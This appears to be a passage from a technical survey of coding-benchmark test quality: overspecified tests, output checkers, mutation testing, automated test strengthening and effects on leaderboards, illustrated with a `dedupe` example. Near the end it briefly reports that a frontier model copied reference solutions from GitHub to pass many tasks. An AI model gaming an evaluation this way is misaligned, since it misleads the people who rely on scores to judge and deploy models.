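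Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, repaired tests on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 202 tasks in 13 programming languages that other benchmarks rarely cover, such as Elixir and Haskell. One model attempts each task, a second judges whether the task or the solver is at fault, and a third repairs the tests or the task description. The cycle repeats until three different judge models accept the task, which took 4.2 rounds on average.

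One of their tasks asks a program to accept a module's description as a binary string as well as in an older format, a list of characters. The original tests also required the program to convert descriptions in the older format to binary, which the task doesn't mention. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 accepted both formats but failed because they didn't convert the older one. The repaired tests still require a binary description to come through unchanged. For the older format, they require only that the program can process it, and all three patches pass.

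On 63 tasks, the repairs changed the tests but not the description, so the researchers could grade the same Opus patches with both versions of the tests. The share that passed rose from 29.1% to 67.2%. For patches by Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model, it rose from 15.2% to 31.0%.

The changes to the tests must have caused these increases, since nothing else changed. But some of the newly passing patches may still be incorrect, and there was no control like Aggarwal and Hu's forced loosening. The repair process also used solvers' attempts as evidence, and Opus 5.5 was one of the models that helped refine the tests at the end. Looking at attempts helps find unfair assertions, but it also makes it easier to fit the new tests to those attempts. A fairer measurement would use patches from solvers that played no part in the repair.

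### Replacing a stored answer with an output checker

Loosening works for `dedupe` because sorting turns every valid result into the same list. Often no such trick exists, as in the topological sorting problem described earlier, and the author needs an output checker instead. Here is one for `dedupe`:

```python
def is_valid(items):
    given = list(items)
    output = dedupe(given)
    if output is None:      # the function changed the list it was given
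        output = given
    return sorted(output) == sorted(set(items))

def test_duplicates():
    for items in ([3, 1, 3, 2], [1, 2, 2, 3], [5], []):
        assert is_valid(items)
```

This version also accepts a function that removes the duplicates in place and returns nothing. The specification can validly be read to allow this, but the loosened test would reject it. Without the copy in the first line, a program that emptied the original list and returned an empty one would pass, because the checker would compare the result with the emptied list.

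The checker needs no stored answers, so the author can run it on any number of inputs, including random ones. Even this small set catches the careless program, which crashes on the empty list. A checker can therefore remove both false rejections and false acceptances.

Fu and colleagues ask a model to write a checker if a problem has several valid outputs, allows rounding errors, or leaves format details such as line order open. *CodeContests+* estimates that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several valid outputs. The share is smaller in some collections. Of the 39 USA Computing Olympiad problems in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), 33 have one correct sequence of words or numbers, so an ordinary comparison is enough. The other six needed custom checkers. One of these six asks for a best value and an arrangement that achieves it. Its checker confirms that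 the value is right, then rebuilds the solution from the submitted arrangement to see whether it is valid.

Checkers can be slow, so *ScaleBox* (2026), a system for running code tests at scale, first compares the output with the stored answer and calls the checker only if they differ. This shortcut is safe as long as the stored answer is valid, but if the reference solution has a bug, a program with the same bug will match the stored answer and pass without the checker running.

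Checkers can also reject correct answers. *CodeContests+* reports that this is the most common mistake models make when they write checkers for problems with several valid outputs. To test each checker, *CodeHacker* has a model invent a wrong output that looks plausible, which the checker should reject, and an unusual but valid output, which it should accept. The model may be wrong about which outputs are valid, so it works only with tiny inputs and writes out its reasoning, and a second model reviews the result. Human experts had to intervene in fewer than 5% of cases, usually because checking an answer was itself a hard problem, such as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels.

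The same two-sided test is easy to run on the `dedupe` checker. For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, the checker correctly accepts `[2, 3, 1]` and rejects `[1, 2]`. But it also accepts the Python set `{1, 2, 3}`, because `sorted` turns it into a list. Someone who thinks the specification requires a list needs to add a line that checks the type.

Some test authors can check only part of what makes an answer right. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent must predict positions in six sequences and save them in a file. The verifiers that *Veritas* generated check that every sequence has an entry and that each position is a whole number within the sequence. They correctly rejected the missing and damaged files in the pool, but a well-formed file of random positions would presumably pass too. Checking a necessary property avoids false rejections, but the author still needs a way to tell good answers from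 bad ones.

### Filtering and correcting model-written tests

Builders with many model-written test suites can repair or discard them automatically if they have one program known to be correct. Chen and colleagues ran each suite on the reference solution and discarded it if the reference failed. They report that the original suites rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs, depending on the model that wrote the tests, and that the remaining suites rejected at most 5%. However, only 5% to 39% of the suites remained.

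A suite can also pass the filter by accepting every program. Fewer than 5% of the suites written by Mistral 7B, a small model, passed. A quarter of those that passed accepted every program, and on average the passing suites caught only 54% of incorrect programs. Anyone who uses this filter should therefore also require each suite to reject at least one program known to be wrong.

Wrong expected values had caused most of the failures, so Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong value with what the reference returned, without deleting any assertions, and ran the filter again. The share of usable suites from Qwen2.5-14B rose from 21% to 69%, a factor of 3.3. The share rose more for weaker models, by a factor of 10.6 for Mistral. The corrected suites still rejected at least 94% of wrong programs.

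This repair copies expected values from the reference, which is how overspecified tests arise. Suppose a model writes a test for `dedupe` without ever having seen the reference, and the test expects `[1, 2, 3]`. The reference returns `[3, 1, 2]`, so the procedure changes the expected value to match. The test now requires the original order instead of a sorted one, although the specification requires neither.

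Chen and colleagues had found low error rates on programs written by Qwen models. To check whether those rates depended on which models wrote the programs, they graded a second pool of correct solutions from three other model families.

| Test suites | Correct programs rejected, Qwen pool | Correct programs rejected, second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, filtered only | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, corrected and filtered | 3.6% | 7.5% |
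| Llama-3.1-8B, corrected and filtered | 3.5% | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B, corrected and filtered | 5.9% | 16.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the suites encode incidental properties of one implementation. That may be true, but the correction can't have caused the rise from 1.0% to 6.4%, because those suites had passed the filter as written. For Qwen, the only model with both versions in the table, correcting the suites adds 2.6 percentage points on the first pool and 1.1 on the second. These increases are a small drawback compared with the benefit of having more than three times as many usable suites.

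It is also unclear why the second pool fares worse. It may contain more unusual solutions. Suites favouring programs from their own model family does not seem to explain the difference, because the Llama and Mistral suites should have had no special advantage on the Qwen pool, yet their rates rose even more.

The danger is probably greater when specifications are more open than HumanEval's. For these, a builder could run several independent correct programs before changing an expected value. If their outputs all match the reference's, that value is probably safe to store. Otherwise, the test needs a checker instead of a stored value.

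Every suite that still failed after the correction required an error that the task did not specify. Deleting those requirements raised the share of usable Qwen suites to 82%.

### Adding the missing requirement to the specification

The opposite repair is to keep the test and add its requirement to the specification. For `dedupe`, the specification could include the sentence "Keep the first occurrence of each number, in the original order." The test that expects `[3, 1, 2]` would then be fair, and the sorting program would be wrong. This may be the better repair for the order, because callers might rely on the order. Adding the exact error message to the specification would make the second test fair too, but that test would then check little more than whether the solver can copy the message. The sensible repair for this task is to state the order in the specification and loosen the test's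 check on the message.

After the task description changes, old submissions no longer count as evidence because they were written for a different description. Dobrovolskii and colleagues regrade existing patches when only the tests change, but ask solvers for new ones when the description changes. Wu and colleagues add that solving an original issue and solving a curated specification are different conditions, and that benchmarks should report the source of added requirements and when they were added.

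Dan and colleagues' general rule for SWE-Bench Pro V2 was to add the missing behaviour to the instructions without saying how the reference implements it. They never loosened a test to match the instructions, because they thought this would change what the benchmark measures. For the vuls task, they added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending from the directory name. No system had solved the task before, and all five in their comparison solved it afterwards.

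The argument against loosening the tests is weaker than it looks, because adding a requirement to the task also changes what the benchmark measures. A solver that previously had to work out a good fallback name now has to follow an instruction. The practical advantage of adding a requirement is that the tests stay the same, so the repair can't let in wrong programs that they used to reject.

Dan and colleagues also checked each edit by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, implement the new instructions. The edit went into the benchmark only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This catches instructions that make sense only to someone who already knows the answer. But each edit was tested with only one program, and by the formula given earlier for clean results from small pools, one pass rules out only false rejection rates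 above 95%. Two or three blind solutions from different people would be much more informative.

This repair doesn't work if the test checks how the reference happens to be written, because stating the requirement would give away the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks. They also discarded tasks whose tests contradicted correct instructions, such as one in which the interface takes an `Element` but the test passes a `Document`. Under their rule, they couldn't change the test, even though that would have been a simple repair.

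Zheng, Shang and colleagues repaired the same benchmark a month earlier, in September 2026. According to Aggarwal and Hu, their *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* gathered 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. In 75 of those, the tests were too narrow and enforced strings, types, orders or edge-case behaviour that the task didn't specify. Dan and colleagues report that the group checked its revisions by having models attempt the tasks, rather than by having people solve them blind.

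Starting from public reports takes little effort, but it misses faults that nobody has reported. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 201 (31%) of the 656 tasks that were not among the 75 with narrow tests. Even if many of those flags are wrong, the revision probably left a good number of overspecified tests in place.

Adding many requirements to a description can also turn the task into a different kind of exercise. One task in *Longtail-SWE* originally had a 68-word description asking for a way to merge two statistical summaries. Its tests also cover missing entries, conflicting values, a warning about mixed key types, and merges of three or more summaries. To make the tests fair without changing them, the repair model expanded the description to 401 words, including a phrase that the warning must contain. The tests are now much fairer, but the solver no longer has to decide how merging should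 work.

### Dropping the test or the task

If a test checks something the task never asks for, the simplest repair is to delete the test. The tests for sympy-18199 cover three fixes, but the description mentions only one, so a builder could remove the tests for the other two without losing anything the task requires. If the benchmark identifies tests by name and counts a missing one as a failure, the builder must also take the name off the list or, as Aggarwal and Hu's model did, leave an empty test in its place.

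Deleting an unfair assertion is riskier if it is the only one that covers a real requirement. For example, removing the `dedupe` test for order would leave no check that the function removes duplicates.

Some benchmark builders drop the whole task instead. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every contest problem that needs a custom checker. This keeps grading consistent, but it leaves the benchmark with no problems where correct programs can give different answers, so the benchmark can't test whether model-written tests handle such problems.

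Dropping tasks can also leave too few. Dobrovolskii and colleagues estimate that only 68 of their 202 tasks would have survived the pipeline they built on, which keeps a task only if its description and tests already seem to match. They also cite a warning from another multilingual benchmark project that requiring clear descriptions and unambiguous tests favours small code changes. A builder with thousands of candidate tasks may accept that bias to save work, but someone covering a rare programming language has more reason to repair tasks instead of dropping them.

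### Writing tests for each submission

All the repairs so far work only if the test writer knows how to call the program. In a large feature, the programmer may be free to choose the names of commands, files and settings. The usual solution is to specify all of them in advance, which can make the instructions very long. The website of Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* compares a SWE-Bench Pro task, whose instructions have 6,008 characters and about 39 code symbols, with a realistic request that has 639 characters and no code symbols.

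Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) keeps the short request and adapts the tests instead. Its 100 tasks come from real software projects. One is to add support for multi-step tasks to Harbor, a tool for running AI evaluations. The original developer had Harbor recognise such a task by a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well, and anyone writing a test in advance would have to pick one name.

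For features like this, an expert writes recipes that describe what to test without fixing the interface. One recipe for the Harbor task is to run several steps and check that they execute in order and that the program combines their scores correctly. After a solver submits a patch, grading has four stages:

1. A validation agent reads the patch and the recipes, and writes test scripts that use the names the solver chose.
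2. A judge model reviews the scripts and may ask for changes. It can also throw out the trial if the scripts are invalid or seem to help the patch pass.
3. The final scripts run on several inputs without any model involved.
4. Ordinary tests, written in advance, check behaviour with a fixed interface, such as whether Harbor's existing single-step tasks still work.

The recipes may require only three kinds of things: behaviour that the request describes, conventions of the codebase that affect how it works, and general good practice with no defensible alternative. An example of the third is that an interface that could return 20 million items must limit or divide its results, even if nobody asked for that. These categories are close to the "stated" and "conventional" marks that a reviewer gives when reading a task, although people can disagree about what counts as defensible in the third.

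The method removes the need to guess names, but the scripts can still contain hidden assumptions. Henry Ehrenberg, the benchmark's lead researcher, gives the example of a helper script that accepts only one web address or data format when another would be equally valid. Early versions, in which an agent wrote the tests from a single prompt, failed in many ways.

Snorkel AI checks the process by running it repeatedly on the reference solution, which should always pass, and on an empty solution, which should always fail. The team also tries several reference solutions per task, which better checks how the tests treat other valid designs.

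Because each submission gets its own tests, two solvers may face slightly different standards. The agent also sees the patch before it writes the tests, so it might avoid cases that the patch handles badly. The expert's recipes and the judge model are meant to limit these problems, but they don't guarantee equal treatment. A builder could grade the same patch many times to measure the remaining variation, and grade patches with known bugs to see how often the adapted tests accept them.

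Grading this way also takes longer and costs more, since an agent has to work on every submission, and repeated runs may disagree. It wouldn't be worth the effort for a small function like `dedupe`. It makes more sense for large features where a complete description of the interface would give the solver much of the design.

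## Strengthening tests without adding false rejections

A test suite can accept every valid program and still pass patches that only partly fix a bug, and loosening its tests won't help it catch them. In the SWE-bench task django-11276, the tests check what Django's `escape()` function returns, but they never run `urlize()`, which processes web addresses and depends on that output. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that fixes `escape()`, omits the change that `urlize()` needs, and passes every test.

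The remedy for false acceptances is to add tests. But an added test can only shrink the set of accepted programs, so it may also reject valid ones. Anyone who adds hundreds of tests to a benchmark needs a way to tell whether each newly rejected program was rejected correctly.

### Ways to find missing tests

The simplest way to strengthen a test suite is to look for code that no test runs. Tools can measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. But a test can run a line without checking what it did. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research that found no strong relationship between coverage and how well a suite finds faults, after controlling for the suite's size.

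Mutation testing measures fault detection more directly. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on them. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that fail at least one test. A mutant that passes every test may point to something the tests don't check.

Here are four mutants of the `dedupe` reference, run against the original tests and against the loosened ones, which ignore the order of the numbers and the wording of the error:

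| Change to the reference | Meets the specification | Original tests | Loosened tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `not in result` becomes `in result`, so it returns an empty list | no | fail | fail |
| It looks for a missing value only at the end | no | pass | pass |
| `append(x)` becomes `insert(0, x)`, which reverses the order | yes | fail | pass |
| The error message has different words | yes | fail | pass |

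The original tests have a mutation score of 75%, and the loosened tests have a score of 25%. But only the first two mutants break the specification, and each suite catches one of them. The other two are valid alternatives, so a builder who tried to raise the score would put back the unfair requirements that the repair had removed.

Research on mutation testing usually deals with the narrower problem of equivalent mutants, which no test can catch because they behave exactly like the original program. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) explains that the mutation score can't reach 100% unless someone filters these mutants out. No algorithm can identify all of them, and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats them as rare enough to ignore. Filtering them out doesn't help with the reversed `dedupe`, which is correct but behaves differently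 from the reference.

Language models can write more realistic mutants, including whole patches that look like sensible fixes. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) shows a model the existing tests so that it can write faults they miss, then runs the surviving mutants through a much larger test suite to see which ones fail. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the astronomy library Astropy. The issue requires Astropy to accept certain commands, and the marker "NO" for missing data, in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant violates this requirement by accepting "NO" and "no" but not "No", yet it passes because the existing tests use only the first two spellings.

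Another method is to search for an input on which two programs disagree. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to do this for contest problems. In one problem, the player repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a row and scores the difference between them. For the row 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had passed the benchmark's tests gave 159 and 167 as the highest possible score. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 scores 21 + 61 + 77 = 159. No legal sequence scores higher, so the program that answered 167 is wrong.

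This search doesn't need a stored answer, because if a problem has only one right answer and two programs disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

### When every difference looks like an error

For a task like `dedupe`, disagreement proves much less, because the reference and the sorting program return different orders and both are right.

If the expected output comes from the reference solution, any different output looks like an error. A better search for inputs on which a patch differs from the reference will therefore find more real bugs, but also more cases where the specification leaves the choice open.

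Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches from three coding agents, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They first ran the rest of each project's tests, which the benchmark skips. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference passes. They reran each of those tests 20 times on the reference to rule out chance failures, and ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for trailing spaces.

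The 7.8% is fairly strong evidence of real errors because the extra tests come from files that the original pull request didn't change. Those files were already in the project, so a solver could have read and run them. An existing test can still reject a correct fix, though. In *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, the projects' functional tests rejected 15 of the 119 patches that stopped the attack. The paper warns that such tests can reject a correct patch because it affects unrelated behaviour.

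Wang and colleagues then used their tool, PatchDiff, to look for further differences. It finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It gives a language model both patches and asks for tests that pass on one and fail on the other. If none of the tests separate the patches and some fail on both, the model repairs the failing tests until they pass on the reference. PatchDiff keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs on one patch and fails at least once in 20 runs on the other.

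PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6% of the patches. Wang and colleagues call these patches "suspicious", not wrong. They read 77 of them alongside the issue and the project's code. These are the 77 patches mentioned earlier, of which 22 were incorrect, four were correct and 51 were undecided. The developers' own tests had already caught half of the 22 incorrect patches.

Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference because the reference included changes that the issue didn't require. The other two failed tests on inputs that had no defined result.

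A typical undecided case is matplotlib-25311, in which saving a figure crashes because Python cannot store its drawing canvas. The patch leaves the canvas out of the saved figure, so it is missing after loading, while the reference solution keeps it accessible. The issue description doesn't specify whether the canvas should be accessible after loading.

The researchers estimate that 11% of all patches are wrong. They apply the rate of 22 in 77 to the 260 suspicious patches, which gives about 74, and add 23 that only the developers' tests caught. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the same calculation would give 31%, so the estimate depends heavily on how someone reads a vague issue.

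### UTBoost and SWE-ABS

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also treats the reference as the standard. GPT-4o writes new tests, and the tool flags a task if an accepted patch and the reference give different results on those tests. Two of the authors, each with four years of testing experience, then read the tests and patches and agree on whether the original tests were inadequate.

One of their examples comes from the plotting library seaborn. According to the issue, a curve-fitting function should handle missing data in its two inputs, but the original test has gaps in both at once. An accepted patch raises an error when only one input has a gap. The new test covers that case and is easy to justify from the issue.

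UTBoost found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with weak tests, and its new tests rejected 92 of the 584 previously accepted patches for those tasks. UTBoost also found 79 wrongly accepted patches by repairing the program that reads the test log. Human review of each difference from the reference solution is a sensible guard against false rejections. However, the paper doesn't report how many differences the reviewers dismissed as harmless, so readers can't tell how often patches looked wrong only because they departed from the reference's incidental choices.

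SWE-ABS automates more of the work:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests with the issue, the original tests and the reference in view.
2. A second prompt asks it to find and loosen exact messages, fixed orders and other ties to the reference.
3. It adds tests for relevant lines of code that no test has run.
4. It writes up to two wrong patches per task that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the reference.
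5. If a patch judged equivalent to the reference fails the new tests, the model loosens them. If a patch judged different passes, the model adds a test to catch it.

The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Most of the strength added after the first drafts came from the wrong patches. The first drafts rejected at least one accepted patch on 190 tasks, the coverage step raised this to 198, and the wrong patches raised it to 251.

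The second step helps, but the revised test can still require some of the reference's wording. For one Astropy task, the step replaced an exact error message with a check that the message contains "expected", "found", "first column" and two column names. A message that said "required column 'time' is missing" would still fail.

The vote in the fourth step offers limited protection against false rejections because the models compare each patch with the reference, not the specification. Their labels matched a human's on 98 of 100 patches, but the human was also comparing patches with the reference. The paper's example of an equivalent patch differs from the reference only by a missing comment, so no test that runs the program could distinguish the two. A valid alternative that behaves differently counts as wrong, and the fifth step then writes a test to reject it. One line in the models' prompt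 reduces this risk by instructing them to ignore a changed parameter if the issue doesn't specify its value.

Yu, Cao and colleagues therefore inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose tests still required choices made in the reference solution. In pytest-7205, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed a value of raw bytes. The reference fixes the crash and also limits the displayed value to 42 characters, although the function it uses has a default limit of 240. A new test required the output to be at most 42 characters. The researchers revised or removed such assertions before calculating their main results.

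*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the reported false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 out of 500) is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. The new tests rejected patches on only about half of the tasks, so roughly a fifth of the tasks they affected needed correction.

Even after the corrections, these 53 tasks, about a tenth of the total, account for 23% of the rejected patches. Leaving them out lowers the number of rejections from 2,184 to 1,683. The original tests for these tasks may have been unusually weak, or some of the reference's choices may have remained after the corrections.

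The researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches. In the paper, they attribute 47 to logic errors, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller categories. Their conference slides give a slightly different breakdown and report a kappa of 0.67 between reviewers. Both versions give all 100 patches an error type, but the review sorted patches by what was wrong with them, so it can't be used to estimate how many were valid. Wang and colleagues' reviewers could answer "correct" or "uncertain", and they chose one of those answers for 55 of their 77 patches. The samples aren't directly comparable, because SWE-ABS's tests had already been through a round of corrections, but the difference is large enough to justify a second review that includes those options.

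Some published examples are more convincing than others. According to the django-16527 issue, the "Save as new" button should depend on permission to add objects, but one agent's patch also required permission to change them. The new test rejects the patch by using an account that can add and view objects but not change them, and this rejection is clearly correct.

The paper's opening example, django-10973, is more debatable. The task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The reference converts the password to text first, and 25 accepted patches fail a new test that uses a number as the password. A careful programmer might add the conversion, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't already text.

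The 19.8% therefore includes many real errors and an unknown number of valid patches.

### Building the validator and checker first

Contest tools are safer because the builder decides which inputs are legal and which outputs are correct before looking for hard inputs. *CodeHacker* starts by testing its input validator. A model writes an illegal input that the validator should reject and an unusual but legal one that it should accept, then repairs the validator if it gets either wrong. The output checker goes through the two-sided test described earlier.

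Only then does the tool search for a "hack", the contest term for an input that breaks someone's program. A hack must meet three conditions:

- The validator accepts the input.
- The reference solution passes.
- The target program fails.

The model writes only the test input, so it can't introduce a wrong expected output. The reference solution supplies an answer, but the checker can accept others. As another safeguard, CodeHacker attacks programs that passed a dataset's tests but failed the contest's official ones, so an outside judge has already found them wrong.

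The table shows the effect of each stage on 1,000 problems that need a custom checker.

| Tests | True negative rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| *CodeContests+* as published | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With the repaired validator | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With the repaired checker as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With the hard inputs as well | 96.05% | 96.38% |

The hard inputs raised the true negative rate by 12 points and lowered the true positive rate by only 0.24 points. *CodeHacker* attributes the small loss of true positives to hidden bugs in accepted programs, which is plausible, although a remaining fault in the checker would have the same effect. The validator slightly lowered the true negative rate because some wrong programs had been failing only on illegal inputs. Experts inspected 600 of the generated inputs and found them all legal.

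*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) works in the same order. A model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 almost legal ones, then three candidate validators, and the tool keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. It chooses a checker in a similar way, using 40 sample outputs with known verdicts. The generator then produces small cases exhaustively, large and extreme cases, and cases meant to make slow programs time out.

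AutoCode also uses mutants while protecting correct programs. For interactive problems, where a program exchanges messages with a judging program, AutoCode writes three candidate judges. It ranks them first by whether they accept the reference solution, then by how many mutants they reject.

Zhou and colleagues tested their AutoCode suites on about 196,000 human submissions to 7,538 problems, using the official verdicts as labels. AutoCode falsely rejected 14.1% of correct programs, compared with 31.6% for *CodeContests+*, and falsely accepted 3.7% of wrong ones, compared with 8.6%. Tests can therefore catch more wrong programs without rejecting more correct ones. On 720 newer problems with model-written submissions, AutoCode falsely rejected 1.2% of correct programs and falsely accepted 1.3% of wrong ones.

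These numbers are best compared within each paper. *CodeHacker* reports a false rejection rate of about 4% for *CodeContests+*, while *AutoCode* reports 31.6%. The two studies used different samples of problems and submissions, and *CodeHacker* reproduced the compilers of the contest site Codeforces, which may explain some of the gap.

When AutoCode generates new problems, it also runs an efficient reference solution against a slow, simple one and keeps the problem only if the two agree on every test the slow one finishes. This check raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. A builder can do the same whenever a slow but obvious method exists, so that the expected values don't depend on a single program.

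Repository tasks rarely come with a precise list of valid inputs, but before searching for differences in behavior, a builder can write down which inputs the issue and documentation allow and which results they leave unspecified. This step would have ruled out PatchDiff's two tests with undefined inputs.

### A rule for accepting new tests

*RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, shows why a builder needs both wrong and correct programs to judge a stricter test. The researchers made 11 counterfeit repairs and set aside five valid ones. The benchmark's original rule accepted all 16, so checking it only on valid repairs would have hidden its failure to catch any counterfeits. A different statistical rule caught about a third of the counterfeits without rejecting a valid repair. A more sensitive setting caught seven but rejected one of the five valid repairs.

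A new test should meet three conditions before it enters a suite:

1. It fails a named wrong program. The builder must be able to say which input the program gets wrong and which requirement it breaks, without appealing to the reference's output.
2. It passes every correct solution in the pool.
3. Everything it requires traces to a line of the specification, or to a convention that the builder can name.

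The first condition excludes tests that catch no wrong program. Adding such a test has no known benefit, and it may reject a valid program.

Suppose the pool for `dedupe` contains the reference, the sorting program and the program that reverses the order. The known wrong programs are the one that looks for a missing value only at the end and the one that returns the list unchanged.

| Proposed test | Fails a wrong program | Passes the pool | Traces to the specification | Decision |
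|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[None, 1]` must raise a `ValueError` | yes | yes | yes | accept |
| `[3, 1, 3, 2]` must give `[3, 1, 2]` | yes | no | no | reject |
| `[5]` must give `[5]` | no | yes | yes | reject |
| The tuple `(1, 1)` must give `[1]` | yes | yes | no | reject |

The accepted test is short:

```python
def test_missing_at_start():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        dedupe([None, 1])
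```

The added test catches the program that checks only the last item, which both the original and the loosened tests missed. The test follows from the sentence "If the list contains a missing value, raise a clear error", and `ValueError` is the conventional type for that error.

The tuple test shows why the third condition is necessary. A tuple is a Python sequence like a list, but it can't be changed. All three programs in the pool happen to handle tuples, and the program that returns its input unchanged fails the test, so the test meets the first two conditions. But under the specification, the input is always a list. A correct program that called `items.copy()`, which works on lists but not on tuples, would crash on this test.

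The pool helps builders notice when they have read an extra requirement into the task. A builder may convince themselves that "removes duplicates" implies keeping the original order, but they have to reconsider that reading when the sorting program fails.

Among the published examples, the rule accepts the "Save as new" test and rejects the 42-character limit. It accepts the test that supplies a number as a password only if the builder can name a convention that requires the conversion. If reviewers can't agree, the builder can leave the test out, or add the requirement to the specification and collect new solutions.

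The pool will never contain every valid program, so the builder should also read a sample of the patches that the new tests reject and label each one "wrong", "valid" or "undecided". If 59 independent patches are all wrong, the builder can be 95% confident that valid patches make up less than about 5% of the rejections. The sample should include at most one or two patches per task to keep them close to independent.

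## Effects on scores, rankings and training

People use test verdicts to compare models, to choose which one to buy, and to train new ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. OpenAI uses coding scores in its deployment and safety decisions. A verifier's errors therefore affect these decisions as well as leaderboards, though they affect some decisions much more than others.

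### Why scores can change a lot and rankings only a little

Aggarwal and Hu recalculated the scores of the 30 highest-ranked SWE-bench Verified submissions, counting every patch that passed their loosened tests as a solution. Each submission gained between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median gain of 45. The top score rose from 396 tasks to 439, and 28 of the 30 submissions changed rank.

These gains are an upper bound, because loosened tests also accept some wrong patches. When the researchers loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, as a control, each submission gained only 2 to 6 tasks, but those tasks had far fewer failed patches to regrade. As a rough correction, if weaker tests alone let through 29% of the failed patches on flagged tasks, as they did on the control tasks, the average gain would fall from about 44 tasks to about 23, which is still almost five percentage points.

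If unfair tests reject the same share of every agent's correct programs, all the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if the tests lower every agent's pass rate by the same number of points. For example, a 30-point drop on a quarter of the tasks would lower every agent's overall score by 7.5 points.

Loosening the tests would reorder the top SWE-bench Verified submissions, because their scores are close and some would gain more than others. Only 43 tasks separate first place from thirtieth, an average of one or two between neighbours, while the gains differ by as many as 27 tasks. A submission called JoyCode would gain 33 tasks but fall from 14th to 24th. One that uses GPT-5.2 would gain 60 and rise from 23rd to 14th.

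Nearly every submission changed rank, but strong agents still generally beat weak ones. The bottom six submissions remain the bottom six, and the old top five are all still in the top seven. Based on the published scores, the rank correlation between the old and new orders is about 0.87, where 1 would mean no change.

Exact ranks among the top agents meant little even before the tests were loosened. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, estimate that two top SWE-bench Verified agents must differ by about 6.3 points for a comparison to detect the difference reliably. The largest gap between neighbours in the top ten is 1.4 points. When they applied stricter tests, 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores swapped places, but deleting the same share of passes at random swapped about as many. They also simulated false rejections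 at a common rate of 5% to 25%, which didn't separate any neighbouring pair. They recommend grouping agents into tiers when their scores are too close to distinguish reliably. Even JoyCode and the GPT-5.2 submission, which swap places when the tests are loosened, are less than three points apart both before and after the change.

False rejections do more damage when someone reads a score as a measure of what a model can do. When repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had corrected. Every earlier setup had failed 18 of these tasks, and after the corrections all the frontier systems solved 15. The software that applied the hidden tests also crashed if a patch had edited the same data file as the tests, even when a correct patch had to edit that file. Two models lost 44 runs this way.

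The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. Fairer grading explains only part of this score, because the researchers also dropped 89 tasks and the models are newer. The fixes were public before the models were trained, so some of the solutions may come from memory. Still, many of the old failures did not reflect the limits of current models.

### How a model can score above the share of sound tasks

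The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If no submission could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. If it solved only 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed more than half of the broken ones.

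OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes some that are too easy to pass because their tests have low coverage and accept incomplete fixes. These tasks can explain only part of the score. Without them, about 25% of the tasks were still broken according to one OpenAI review and 23% according to the other, so a model that passed all the rest, including the low-coverage ones, would score about 75% to 77%. The remaining few points must come from tasks whose tests were too strict or whose prompts were incomplete or misleading.

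An overspecified test rejects only programs that make a different choice from the reference solution, so a solver can still pass these tasks. The top 30 Verified submissions solve 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. A solver sometimes guesses the expected detail because it is the most natural choice, or infers it from the surrounding code.

In other cases the solver finds the reference solution. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks is almost 16% of the benchmark. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of it, but probably not much. In the other repair of the same benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into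 passes.

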